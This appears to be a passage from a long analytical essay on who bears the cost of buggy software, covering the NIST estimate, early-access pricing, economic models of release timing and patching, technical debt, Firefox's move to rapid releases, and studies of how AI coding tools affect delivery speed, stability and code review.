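The NIST study, the most famous estimate of what bad software costs, put the cost of inadequate testing to the US economy at $59.5 billion a year. According to IT World Canada, users bore 64% of that and developers 36%, which makes the users' share about $38 billion. Software sales in 2000 totaled about $180 billion, so on these figures users lost roughly another dollar for every five spent on software.

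The $59.5 billion is the difference between the real world and one in which developers find and remove every bug instantly, which nobody could achieve. The researchers asked industry experts what improvement was feasible and arrived at a saving of $22.2 billion. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a complaint about faults that companies could reasonably have caught, though part of that saving would go to developers.

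Even so, the evidence behind both figures is thin. The researchers surveyed makers and users of software in two industry groups, transport equipment and financial services. They estimated a cost of $5.85 billion for the two groups and scaled it up to the whole economy by number of employees. Only fourteen software developers took part, ten in transport equipment and four in financial services, yet the estimate of about $21 billion for developers nationwide is based on their answers. The user samples were larger, at 179 and 98, but only 20% and 7% of the people approached responded.

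Some of the results are also hard to believe. The average "minor" error in the car and aerospace survey cost about $4 million. At small companies, major errors cost sixteen times as much as minor ones, while at large companies the minor errors cost more. Respondents had about 25 minutes for some 40 questions, so many were probably guessing. The study gives some reason to think that users bear a large part of the cost of faults, but its billion-dollar estimates are unreliable.

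Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, came closer to measuring a customer's experience by asking people to use their computers normally for an hour and log every frustrating episode, with a reminder if ten minutes passed without a report. The 234 participants with usable responses lost an average of 11% to 20% of the hour. The range is wide because 33 reports gave an impossible loss of more than an hour. The researchers got the lower figure by assuming that these people had filled in the hours box by mistake, and the higher one by counting each of these reports as a full hour.

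Studies from the 2000s had put the loss at 44% to 50%. Computers may have improved since then, but the studies also used different methods. One of the older studies told participants to report at least three frustrating experiences, whereas 37% of Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants reported none.

Faulty software caused only some of the trouble. Of the 185 incidents, 50 (27%) involved a system that froze or crashed or a function that didn't work. Another 95 (51%) concerned how easy the product was to use or whether it did what people needed. Most of these were design problems, such as pop-ups and things that were hard to find, but a few, such as corrupted files and erratic mice, may have been faults. The remaining 40 were mainly slow computers and bad connections, which could have come from poor software or old equipment.

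These are shares of incidents, and the researchers don't give the time lost to each kind. If a crash or freeze took about as much time as any other incident, clear faults took about two to three minutes of each hour, or more than an hour in a 40-hour week. But the study can't show how many of the faults the sellers knew about, or whether more testing would have caught them.

Participants said whether the problem had happened before for only 107 of the 185 incidents, and in 84% of those it had. Somebody whose program freezes for the tenth time isn't discovering anything for the company. In one respect this is a stronger complaint than unpaid testing, because the customer keeps suffering from a fault after finding it has stopped being useful to anyone.

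Companies may also notice these losses less than they used to. One of Hanselman's readers pointed out that in the 1990s a company had to pay for support calls and thousands of patch disks after a bad release. Customers now search a forum for a solution, or give up and buy a different brand next time, and the company can only guess what the fault cost it. Hertzum and Hornbæk paid each participant £5, more than most people get for reporting a bug, for about half an hour of signing up and answering questions.

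### What customers get in return

Defenders of early release can say that customers get something in return for testing because they get the product sooner, and this is often true. Minecraft stayed in public beta from 2009 to 2011 and gained more than 1.8 million players, who brought in over $33 million. They played a game they liked long before it was finished, and their money let its creator quit his day job to work on it. Customers can also benefit when their reports lead to quicker repairs.

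Getting a product sooner benefits only people who would rather have a faulty version now than a working one later, and a company that hides the faults makes that choice for its customers. The reader who asked whether he was paid for testing also said he would gladly wait a little longer for software that worked.

A lower price would be a more convincing form of payment, but early buyers don't reliably get one. According to Steamworks Documentation, most developers start below their intended final price. But when Lin and colleagues compared prices for about 300 paid games that had left early access, only 30% had become more expensive, while 48% cost the same and 21% had become cheaper. Early buyers of the games that became cheaper had paid extra. Developers may have changed how they set prices since 2016, or some may have planned increases that they never made. One angry reviewer had paid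 $16 for a game whose developers later abandoned it and cut the price to 99 cents.

Even a real discount is poor compensation for a rare and serious fault. Suppose that 10,000 people each save $5 on a program, and a bug costs 100 of them $500 each. As a group, the customers save $50,000 and lose $50,000, so they break even. But 9,900 of them are $5 better off and 100 are $495 worse off. The discount could be fair payment for small annoyances that everybody shares, but those 100 people would need a refund or compensation, regardless of what the law entitles them to.

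Hanselman put part of the blame on users: "We want it now and we like it beta." He cited people who complained that recent versions of the iPhone's software looked dated. Those complaints show that people want something new, which is different from being willing to put up with crashes. Reviews of early-access games support his view better. The median share of positive reviews was 88% during early access and 69% afterwards, although the developers had presumably improved the games in the meantime. Perhaps people forgive faults they expected. Early buyers may also be more tolerant or more devoted to begin with, as Lin and colleagues point out, in which case their reviews are weak evidence of what other customers would accept.

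Even if many people like betas, a company can have trouble finding volunteers to test new versions while everyone else keeps the stable one. One programmer who commented on Hanselman's post said that customers demanded new features the same day but never had time to look at his test versions. He heard from them only once the software was live, often about problems he had already fixed in the test version they had ignored. A company in his position has a good reason to learn from real use, but it could still offer a discount to anyone willing to try the new version first.

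## When a company should stop testing and release

Another month of testing costs a company wages and sales, but a fault usually costs more to repair once customers have the program. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes the classic version of the release problem, in which the company looks for the release date with the lowest total cost of testing, delay and repairs. If testing or delay is expensive enough, that date is the earliest possible one, with no testing at all. The total includes only the company's own costs, so the cheapest date for the company may be a bad one for its customers.

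### How quickly users find bugs

August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, added customers to the calculation, because many programs now report their own crashes over the internet. They describe the search for bugs with this equation:

dD/dt = λ(t) × (B − D)

In the equation dD/dt = λ(B − D), B is the number of bugs when the company stops adding features and only tests and repairs. D is the number people have found so far, so B − D is the number still undiscovered. The left side, dD/dt, is the speed at which D grows, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which people find each remaining bug. If λ is 0.1 a month, a company with 1,000 undiscovered bugs finds about 100 a month. Once only 100 are left, it finds about ten a month for the same wages.

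Before release, λ depends on how hard the company tests. August and Niculescu assume that the company stops looking for bugs when it releases the program. From then on, λ is the number of users multiplied by the share who send reports and by how much each reporter contributes. While λ stays constant, B × e^(−λt) bugs remain undiscovered after t months, where e is about 2.718.

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 bugs, which the company finds at a rate of 0.1 a month per bug and users find at a combined rate of 0.5. After six months of in-house testing, 1,000 × e^(−0.6), or about 549 bugs, remain. If the company then releases the program, users cut the number to 549 × e^(−1.5), or about 122, by month 9. If the company keeps testing in-house until month 9, about 407 remain. The table shows both plans to month 12, assuming the company fixes each bug as soon as someone finds it.

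| Bugs remaining | Release at month 6 | Release at month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 549 | 549 |
| Month 9 | 122 | 407 |
| Month 12 | 27 | 91 |

About 18 days after the early release, the program has fewer bugs than in-house testing would leave at month 9. Without users, the company would need 21 months to get down to 122 bugs.

Somebody who buys at month 9 therefore gets a much better program if the company released it at month 6. The program improved because earlier buyers, who started with 549 bugs, ran into faults that later buyers avoid. If only the number of bugs at month 9 mattered, the company should have skipped testing. With users finding bugs from the first day, about 11 would be left by month 9, but the first customers would have started with all 1,000.

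The constant user rate is a simplification. In August and Niculescu's model, the rate starts at zero and grows as people buy the program. If it rose steadily from zero to 1.0 over the three months, it would still average 0.5 and leave 122 bugs at month 9, but the first buyers would have used the program with most of its bugs for longer.

A startup with a handful of customers shouldn't expect them to find most of the bugs, because they may never find as many as its own testers would. At a user rate of 0.05, 472 bugs would remain at month 9, more than with in-house testing.

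A company can also keep testing after release. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a company that does this can release earlier, with more bugs, and still have fewer failures over the product's life. In the example above, continued testing would cut the number of bugs at month 9 from 122 to 91.

Automatic error reports often include details of the customer's computer, which helps testers reproduce faults that depend on those details. August and Niculescu quote an October 2002 memo to customers in which Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said error reports had helped the company address 29% of errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it in the first service pack, a large bundle of patches. He said the reports had also helped eliminate more than half of all Office XP errors by its second service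 pack. Ballmer was counting errors rather than bugs. A few common bugs can cause most crashes, so Microsoft may have fixed far fewer than half of the bugs.

Sorting reports also takes work. By 2010, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day. Most must have been repeats, but August and Niculescu cite a study in which recognising a duplicate bug report could take more than 20 minutes. At 20 minutes a report, Mozilla would have needed over 100,000 people to read them all by hand.

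In August and Niculescu's model, the company weighs its revenue against the costs of testing, processing reports, repairing bugs and losing goodwill. Lost goodwill grows with the number of users and the number of bugs in the software they use. Customers' trouble affects the release date only through lost goodwill and lost sales, so the model leaves out harm that causes neither, such as an afternoon's work lost by a customer who blames herself.

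August and Niculescu found that when more users agree to send bug reports, a company should sometimes release later. This holds if reports are expensive to process compared with lost goodwill and users find bugs slowly compared with the company. If lost goodwill matters more than processing costs, the company should release earlier, provided that it can repair the faults quickly. In their numerical illustration, either effect moves the best release date by about 5% at most.

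A beta test gets users' help before anybody has paid. If enough volunteers joined at month 6 to raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.3, 223 bugs would remain at month 9, more than paying users would leave but far fewer than the company would leave on its own. August and Niculescu found that a company with careful methods and cheap report processing tends to delay release as its beta group grows, to use the group for longer. The games company Blizzard, for example, enlarged and extended a beta test at the same time. When processing is expensive, a company tends to release earlier as the group grows.

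### What cheap patches do to the release date

Patches cost little to distribute, so most of the expense is in writing them. If a patch takes $100,000 of work, it costs $100 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and ten cents for a company with a million. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents a model in which a company with a larger market therefore gains more by releasing early with more bugs and spending more on patches afterwards. In the same model, market size has no such effect on the quality of physical goods, which the maker has to repair one by one.

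Arora and colleagues concluded that a monopolist, a company with no competitors, releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, although someone who shares Pogue's view of buggy releases might expect it to release too early. The monopolist's most profitable price is too high for some people who would benefit from the program. With fewer customers to share the fixed cost of patching, the company has less reason to invest in patches, so it tests for longer instead.

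For example, suppose releasing three months early adds $6 million to the cost of patching and is worth $10 to each user, after subtracting the trouble caused by bugs. At a low price the program has a million users, who gain $10 million, so the early release is worthwhile. At the monopolist's higher price it has 500,000 users, who gain $5 million, so the monopolist would do better to wait even if it could collect all of that gain.

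"Best for society" here means the largest total gain, whoever receives it. An early release can be best for society even if the first buyers lose money, as long as later buyers and the company gain more than the first buyers lose. The conclusion therefore doesn't refute the complaint that early buyers do unpaid testing. It also comes from a theoretical model, so it doesn't show that any particular company tests too much.

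In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang added a competitor to their model and found that the company whose product offers customers more value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the company spends more on patching it. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied patches for security flaws shared by several vendors. They found evidence that a vendor's patching time depends on both the rivals and the companies in other markets that share the flaw. Their data cover only repairs after release, so the study doesn't test whether competition leads companies to release earlier.

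Making a company bear more of the cost of its bugs, as liability law can do, will not necessarily lead it to test longer. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) models online services, where the vendor runs the program and so bears more of the cost when it fails. In the model, such a vendor does best to release earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run the program themselves, and to patch a smaller share of those defects.

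A monopolist can also release new versions too often. A new version of a word processor can often open old files, but the old version can't open new ones. Each person who upgrades makes the old version less useful to people who still use it. Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *The neo-Luddite's lament*, showed that a monopolist may release more of these upgrades than is best for society. The same company could therefore release its first version too late and later versions too often.

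Early buyers don't get a discount for finding bugs. *Lagged Network Externalities and Rationing in a Software Monopoly* (Di Maria and Köttl, 2002) models a monopolist that sells a program in two periods. The more people buy in the first period, the more bugs they find and the better the program is in the second. Although this seems a good reason to charge early buyers less, the company can charge them more because they value the program most and would lose most by waiting.

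Di Maria and Köttl found that a low introductory price is never the best strategy if the company sells in both periods. If the future is not discounted and the improvement is worth at most half of what the keenest user gets from the program in one period, their formulas give prices of 0.84 in the first period and 0.37 in the second. Early buyers use the program for both periods, but they still pay slightly more per period than later buyers, and they get the buggier version first. This may help to explain why Lin and colleagues found that so few games became more expensive after leaving early access.

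### Code that a company may throw away

Startups often have a further reason to accept low quality, which is that they may soon throw the code away. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, compare quick, messy code to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later without having to. The startup saves money now and pays for the repairs only if the product succeeds. In their model, the quick version is the better choice when

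C_r − C_s > δ[pD + (1 − p)ΔΠ]

C_r is the cost of building the product robustly, C_s is the cost of building it quickly, and D is the later cost of making the quick version robust. The chance that people want the product is p, and δ discounts money the startup will pay or receive later. If the product failed and the startup reused parts of its code, the robust code would be worth ΔΠ more than the quick code.

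A startup might be able to build a robust version for $100,000, or a quick one for $40,000 that would need $80,000 of repairs if it succeeded. With a one in four chance of success, the expected repair bill is $20,000. The quick version's expected total is therefore $60,000, which makes it clearly better, even though a success would cost $120,000. This assumes the startup would reuse nothing after a failure and doesn't discount the future.

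The answer changes if the startup expects to pivot and the robust code would be worth $70,000 more in its next product. Building quickly would then cost it an expected $52,500 on top of the $20,000 for repairs, a total of $72,500, which is more than the $60,000 it saves. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari therefore distinguish experiments that will "kill" an idea from those that will "steer" the company to another. A team that will abandon the field if nobody buys should build quickly, but a team that would sell the same payment system to different customers has more reason to build it properly.

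A startup that takes shortcuts should also require stronger evidence of demand before it expands. In one illustrative calculation, a startup with no technical debt should commit to a product once it is 57% sure that people want it, while one with a large debt should wait until it is 88% sure. The case for shortcuts is weaker now that AI can write code cheaply, because the robust version no longer costs so much more than the quick one.

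The argument doesn't cover every shortcut. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a debt "toxic" if it can cost the startup money whether or not the product succeeds, such as a security hole or a database without backups. They also warn against saving money on measurement. If a startup can't tell how customers use its product, it has spent money on a test without learning the result.

The test for toxic debt is whether a shortcut would have cost anything if the startup closed tomorrow. The answer depends on whose losses count. A bug that wastes a hundred hours of customers' time may cost a failed startup nothing. The model includes only the startup's own money, so it can explain why a founder would rationally sell poor code, but it doesn't show that customers should have to put up with it. The model is also purely theoretical and has not yet been tested on real startups.

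### What the models leave out

August and Niculescu treat all bugs as equally harmful, so in the worked example 122 bugs are always better than 407. But one of the 122 might expose patients' medical records, and patching it would not make those records private again. In a preliminary calculation with bugs of different severity, August and Niculescu found that a company releases later when a larger share of the bugs are severe.

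They also assume that repairs never introduce new bugs, and that users get each patch as soon as the company finishes it. In practice, patches don't always work. Hurley (2022) reports that five fixes by Dell in May 2021 still left Windows computers open to attack, and that VMware released a patch that October which attackers could get around. One analyst he interviewed thought companies were cutting testing short because customers needed the repair at once.

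Many users don't install working patches. August, Dao and Kim give the example of WannaCry, malicious software that struck more than 200,000 computers two months after a patch was available. Some users have reason to hesitate, because a bad patch can crash a computer.

Unpatched computers can harm people who never bought the program, because an infected machine may spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The economist Tunca told *Government Technology* that installing patches takes time and sometimes paid help, so many people put it off and worms spread. Neither the company nor its customer pays for all of the damage to others, so the release date that suits them both may be too early for everyone else. Popularity makes this worse. In the model in *Internet Security, Vulnerability Disclosure, and Software Provision* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2005), programs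 with more users attract more attackers, although more users also find ordinary bugs faster.

Buyers can discourage a company from releasing too early only if they can judge quality. August and Niculescu assume that bugs slow sales, which gives the company a reason to keep testing. But a customer who can't see the bugs before buying may pay as much for a program with 549 bugs as for one with 122. Choi and colleagues found that a company has less incentive to announce security holes than would be best for society. However, attackers can learn from an announcement where to look. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that keeping a hole secret until the patch is ready reduces the risk of attack but leaves users exposed without knowing it.

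Finally, users don't find all bugs at the same rate. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) explains that a given input tests only one path through a program and can't reveal a bug on another. If 50 of the 549 bugs at release lie on paths that people use a hundredth as often as the others, about 49 of those 50 will remain after three months. A program can therefore seem reliable while it still has nearly all the bugs on its rarely used paths. Some bugs, such as a security hole that lets a thief copy files, also give no sign that anything is wrong.

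Criminals search for such holes and don't report them. Some companies therefore run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the first valid report of a security flaw. Gal-Or and colleagues modelled these as a race between friendly and criminal hackers. In their model, a bounty makes it more likely that a friendly hacker finds a severe flaw first, and under some conditions the company can then profitably release earlier. They regard bounties as a supplement to a company's own testing, not a replacement. Bounties also show that a company can pay outsiders for finding faults after release.

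### When early release benefits users

The worked example also shows which users gain. Suppose the program would be worth $20 a month to each user, beyond its price, if it had no bugs. Each remaining bug loses a casual user two cents a month and an accountant who depends on the program ten cents. If both buy at month 6, the casual user gets $60 of use in the first three months and loses about $17 to bugs, so she is about $43 better off. The accountant loses about $85 to bugs and is about $25 worse off.

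The accountant would do better to wait. By month 9 the casual users have found so many bugs that the remaining ones cost him only about $12 a month. If the company had tested in-house until then, the remaining bugs would have cost him $41 a month and the program would not have been worth using. The early release therefore benefits both of them if he knows to wait. If the company lets him believe that the program is finished, he loses money to bugs while helping to improve the program for everybody else.

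This arrangement works only if enough customers are like the casual user. If every customer were an accountant and knew the product had bugs, nobody would buy it at month 6 and nobody would find the bugs. The company would then have to keep testing, offer a discount or pay volunteers. It might be tempted to keep quiet about the bugs instead, and this is where its interests conflict most with its customers'.

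Users are also more likely to benefit if the company can handle the faults they report. A company that receives a thousand reports a week but can check only a hundred will leave customers with faults that users have already reported. Gal-Or and colleagues name similar conditions for releasing earlier with a bug bounty, including having enough staff to sort the reports and being able to release safe fixes without a long backlog.

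Quick repairs may be enough for a note-taking app that keeps backups, but they don't help a patient who has already received the wrong dose because of a bug.

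## Whether faster releases make software less reliable

Advocates of continuous delivery think that small, frequent, well-tested releases make software more reliable as well as quicker to improve. Continuous delivery means keeping a program ready for release at all times and changing it in small steps. Its advocates disagree with much of the argument so far, which is based on the assumption that a company gives up some reliability when it releases sooner.

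Small releases make faults easier to trace. If a yearly release contains 300 changes and the program starts crashing, any of them could be the cause, and whoever wrote the faulty one may have forgotten how it works. If a release contains three changes, engineers have only three to check and can undo them all without losing a year's work.

Frequent releases also push a company to automate. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the writer Gene Kim recalls that releases used to involve hundreds of error-prone manual steps and caused so much chaos that companies dared to make them only once a year. A company that releases every day can't do all that work by hand. DORA, a research group that has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, grew out of work Kim did with two colleagues in 2013. Kim says that speed isn't enough by itself and that a company also needs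 automated tests, monitoring of the live program, and a design that lets each team change its own part without waiting for the others.

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. It asked how often they released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, and how quickly they recovered from a failed release. It also measured delivery instability, which is how often changes to live software fail or need unplanned repair.

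DORA then sorted the respondents into seven groups. Two of these groups, which together made up about 40% of respondents, were faster than average and had stable software. DORA therefore calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth". Another 15% of respondents were slow and stable, and 7% were slow and unstable. DORA cites the slow and unstable group as a warning against "speed without stability", although it describes that group as releasing slowly.

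The survey shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that speeding up makes a team more stable. Expert typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, yet any typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, good automated tests might let a team release daily with few failures. A team that copied the daily releases without the tests could have more failures than before.

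Delivery instability also differs from the reliability that customers notice, because it measures the share of releases that fail, not how many failures customers see or how long they last. If a company releases once a month, and a quarter of its releases fail and take two days each to repair, its customers get three failures and six days of trouble a year. If another company makes 250 releases a year, and 4% of them fail for an hour each, its customers get ten failures but only ten hours of trouble. Readers of a news site would probably prefer the second company, but a hospital might prefer the first if even a short failure could lose a patient's records.

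### Firefox before and after

Mozilla's Firefox browser provides a comparison of slow and fast releases within one organisation. Until March 2011, Mozilla released major versions about a year apart. It then switched to releasing a new one every six weeks, partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome, which already had short release cycles.

Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, compared versions from the last year of the old release cycle with versions from the first year of the new one. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, extended the analysis and asked Mozilla staff to explain the results. Both papers rely on automatic crash reports and the bugs that testers linked to them, so they cover crashes but not other faults, such as a page that prints badly.

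Under the short cycle, users ran into about as many new bugs per day as before, and the number of crashes per day did not change significantly. The comparison covers only seven major versions and 29 minor ones, so it could be too small to detect a moderate difference.

Mozilla seemed to fix bugs faster under the short cycle, when the median repair took six days, than under the long one, when it took 16. But it fixed a smaller share of the bugs that appeared after release. It fixed at least half of them in almost every version from the long cycle, and less than half in every version from the short one. These results may be connected, because a bug has no repair time until someone fixes it. If engineers put off the hard bugs, the median falls even if they work no faster. One Mozilla engineer said that the harder bugs now "get pushed out to later releases".

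Firefox also crashed sooner after starting, at a median of 360 seconds, down from 660. These medians cover only sessions that ended in a crash, so they don't show how often the browser crashed overall. Khomh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the bugs had become more annoying.

The short release cycle may not be the main cause. One of the two engineers who answered questions pointed out that the large drop came around the release of Firefox 4, which was the last major version from the long cycle and also had big changes. The other suspected that the cause was the difficulty of combining changes from the roughly 30 separate lines of development Mozilla had under the new system.

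Mozilla's engineers had expected faster releases to make Firefox less stable. *Rapid releases and crashes*, a blog post by a Firefox developer, says they had always relied on long periods of repair before a release and thought Firefox 4 would be their last very stable version. Yet the post gives 1.6 crashes per 100 daily users for version 4.0.1, 1.4 for 5.0.1 and 1.6 for 6.0. Robert Kaiser, who monitored the crashes, replied that such figures were too unreliable to compare and showed only that all the versions were about equally stable.

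### Frequent releases with long testing

Mozilla released a new version of Firefox every six weeks, but tested the features in each one for 12 to 18 weeks first. A new feature went first to Nightly, a version for developers and other contributors, and then moved to a larger group of users every six weeks. Mozilla could release this often because it tested several versions at once, each at a different stage.

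This was a very large staged release. The table shows the approximate size of each group and how many people in it would run into a bug that affects one user in 10,000.

| Version | Users | People affected by the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 100,000 | 10 |
| Aurora | 1 million | 100 |
| Beta | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Public release | 100 million or more | 10,000 or more |

Every version of Firefox reported its own crashes, so Mozilla didn't depend on users to report them. If a feature wasn't ready, engineers could switch it off and try again six weeks later. Under the old cycle, a feature that missed a release might wait more than a year for the next one, which gave programmers a reason to cram in unfinished work.

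However, Mozilla's organised testing became narrower. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's 1,547 mostly manual tests between 2006 and 2012. Testers used almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. They repeated the remaining tests more often, and the median number of runs rose from 51 a day to 127. A Mozilla test engineer told the researchers that the narrower scope was a strength, because testers could examine the riskiest features in depth.

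The number of testers recorded in the system fell from 6,010 under the long cycle to 105 under the short one, but the larger figure covers a much longer period. The median number of testers per day fell only from 1.67 to 1. Still, the engineer agreed that the short cycle made it harder to build a large group of volunteers who resembled ordinary users. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to keep up, but the engineer said the company still often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

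This is close to Pogue's complaint, but it comes from someone on the producer's side. Firefox users had not paid for the browser, though, and some could avoid the frequent changes. Starting with Firefox 10, Mozilla offered companies and schools a version that it supported with patches for about a year. Programmers who wrote extensions for Firefox, such as search bars, had less choice. They had to repair their extensions more often because new versions of the browser broke them.

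A startup can copy Mozilla's release schedule much more easily than its testing. A bug that affects one user in 50 would hit about 2,000 people on Nightly, a test version Mozilla meant for contributors. At a startup with 500 customers and no test version, the same bug would hit ten people who had paid for a working product. Mozilla also had thousands of automated tests, which are worth writing for a browser because basic features such as the "back" button will still be needed next year. A startup that is still deciding what to sell may drop a feature soon after writing a test for it.

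Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed other research and found companies releasing rapidly even in fields that require high reliability. But they judged the measured evidence on the effects weak, because many studies relied on interviews and opinions. The Firefox results therefore support the continuous-delivery view only for an organisation that already tests heavily, and even there reliability stayed roughly the same.

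### What poor code costs later

A company can release often without writing careless code, but a startup in a hurry may do both, and the careless code then becomes technical debt. In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) tried to measure the effects of such debt in 39 commercial programs with 30,737 files. They used software that gives each file a quality score from 1 to 10 and detects problems such as duplicated code and parts that do too much.

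Low-quality files had 15 times as many defects as high-quality ones. Work on the low-quality files took 124% longer on average, and the slowest tasks took up to nine times as long, which matters when a company has promised a customer a repair by a certain date.

At that rate, a startup could soon lose the time it saved by building its product carelessly. If it saved 60 working days, and its programmers then made changes each month that would have taken ten days in good code, those changes would take 22.4 days. The extra 12.4 days a month would use up the saving in about five months. A startup that closed or threw the code away before then would still have saved time, which fits Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari's argument for taking shortcuts when a product will probably fail.

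The calculation assumes that poor code causes the delay, which *Code Red* doesn't establish. Code that handles a difficult problem, such as the tax rules of 30 countries, may be both messy and full of bugs whoever writes it. The researchers also measured each task from when a programmer marked it as "in progress" to the last change made for it, so a task could look slow because someone went on holiday.

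Another reason for caution is that Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the software that produced the quality scores. The programs belonged to CodeScene's customers, and the researchers kept the selection criteria confidential. They also cite an earlier study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, which used a different measure of code quality and found no evidence that breaking coding rules made repairs take longer. Bad code plausibly slows later work, but the figure of 124% may not apply to other companies.

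### Faster coding with AI

AI coding tools are another test of the continuous-delivery view, because they let programmers write changes faster even if their company tests no better than before. If speed alone made software more reliable, these tools should have improved both speed and reliability.

In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work. Those who relied on it more reported faster but less stable delivery than similar people who relied on it less. A year earlier, DORA had linked AI to delivery that was both slower and less stable.

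DORA found that unstable delivery was associated with worse products and more exhausted staff, and found no sign that heavier use of AI reduced this harm. It was testing some people's argument that extra failures don't matter if a team can repair them quickly.

Google Cloud says that making more changes leads to instability in companies without strong automated testing and fast feedback. The trade-off between speed and stability may therefore be a "myth" only for teams with good testing, and a team that speeds up before its testing is good may well face it. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see speed improve before stability, since there is always pressure to move faster. His explanation suggests the instability could be temporary, though it had lasted for two surveys.

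The survey also relies on people's own reports, and 59% of respondents thought that AI had improved their code. Such reports can be wrong. DORA itself cites an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, yet the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. The survey is also old for this subject, since 61% of respondents in mid-2025 never used AI as an agent that makes changes with little supervision.

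DX sells tools for measuring programmers' work. Its *AI in engineering* (2026) uses company records and reports that AI wrote more than half of the code that developers merged into the main program in the second quarter of 2026. It also describes concerns about failure rates, but DX has a commercial interest in those concerns because it sells its services to companies that have them.

CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code for other companies, analysed more than 28 million automated runs. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical company. According to the same summary, CircleCI also found that AI-generated code breaks more often and takes longer to fix.

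With the help of AI, Spotify's developers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then strengthened its checks, reviewing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo bad changes. These company records show how much programmers' work has changed, but without a comparison group they can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened in the same year.

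In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal, in June 2025, of doubling output with AI within a year. They counted each developer's pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, before and after the developer started using AI. They used colleagues who never adopted AI as a comparison group, to allow for changes that affected everyone.

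In April 2026, output per developer was nearly double its earlier level, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same, as did the amount of repair work after merging. By these measures, the extra speed did not make each change less safe.

But the company was making many more changes, so if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, customers would meet more faults in total. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed or that developers fixed in another way. The evidence on output is stronger than the evidence on quality because it has a comparison group, whereas He and colleagues treat differences between AI-written and other pull requests only as correlations. Other companies might also gain less, because this one gave its staff unlimited use of the tools.

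Each human reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and a larger share of their reviews were approvals without a comment. Within months of the goal's announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were. The company has lost little if the automated reviewers catch the same faults as people, but if they miss faults that an experienced programmer would have noticed, some of the resulting problems may appear only after the study ended.

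Human review has weakened elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with one. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the others. Part of this fall could be harmless, because if AI makes a change twice as long and the reviewer leaves the same number of comments, the rate halves.

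Much of the extra code written with AI never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched AI users with comparable developers in data on more than 100,000 GitHub users. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

Developers using the interactive tools wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more code for review and made only 20% more releases, according to Quartz (2026). Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases at the later stages to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

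These figures measure output, not how well the releases worked. They suggest why reliability might hold up for a while as coding speeds up, since some of that human work is checking. A company that removed the delay by approving AI's code unread would release more but lose a chance to catch faults before its customers did. Better automated tests would save the same time more safely.

AI-written code could also create the kind of debt that *Code Red* describes. The evidence that He and colleagues cite is mixed. Their earlier study of open-source projects found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality, but a controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble changing code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

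### Whether software has got worse over time

People who say that software used to be more reliable may be seeing more failures because they use software for more hours. For example, someone who used a computer for two hours a day in 2000, with a failure every ten hours of use, would have had one every five days. If she now uses software for eight hours a day and has a failure every 20 hours, she has one every two and a half days. She sees failures twice as often, even though her software has become twice as reliable per hour of use.

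A fair test would count the same kinds of failure in the same way for decades, and measure how much people used the software and how much harm each failure did. Totals of known bugs are a poor substitute because programs have grown and automatic reports now reveal crashes that nobody used to record.

The studies of release speed and AI don't provide such a series. Khomh and colleagues' crash data cover two years, and He and colleagues followed one company for 28 months. Mäntylä and colleagues covered six years, but they counted tests and testers, not the failures that users met. DORA's research goes back more than a decade, but its 2025 report gives failure rates for that year only. Hertzum and Hornbæk's figures for lost time are lower than those of older studies, but the older studies used different methods, so the figures don't form a series either.

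## Whether early releases and pivots make better companies

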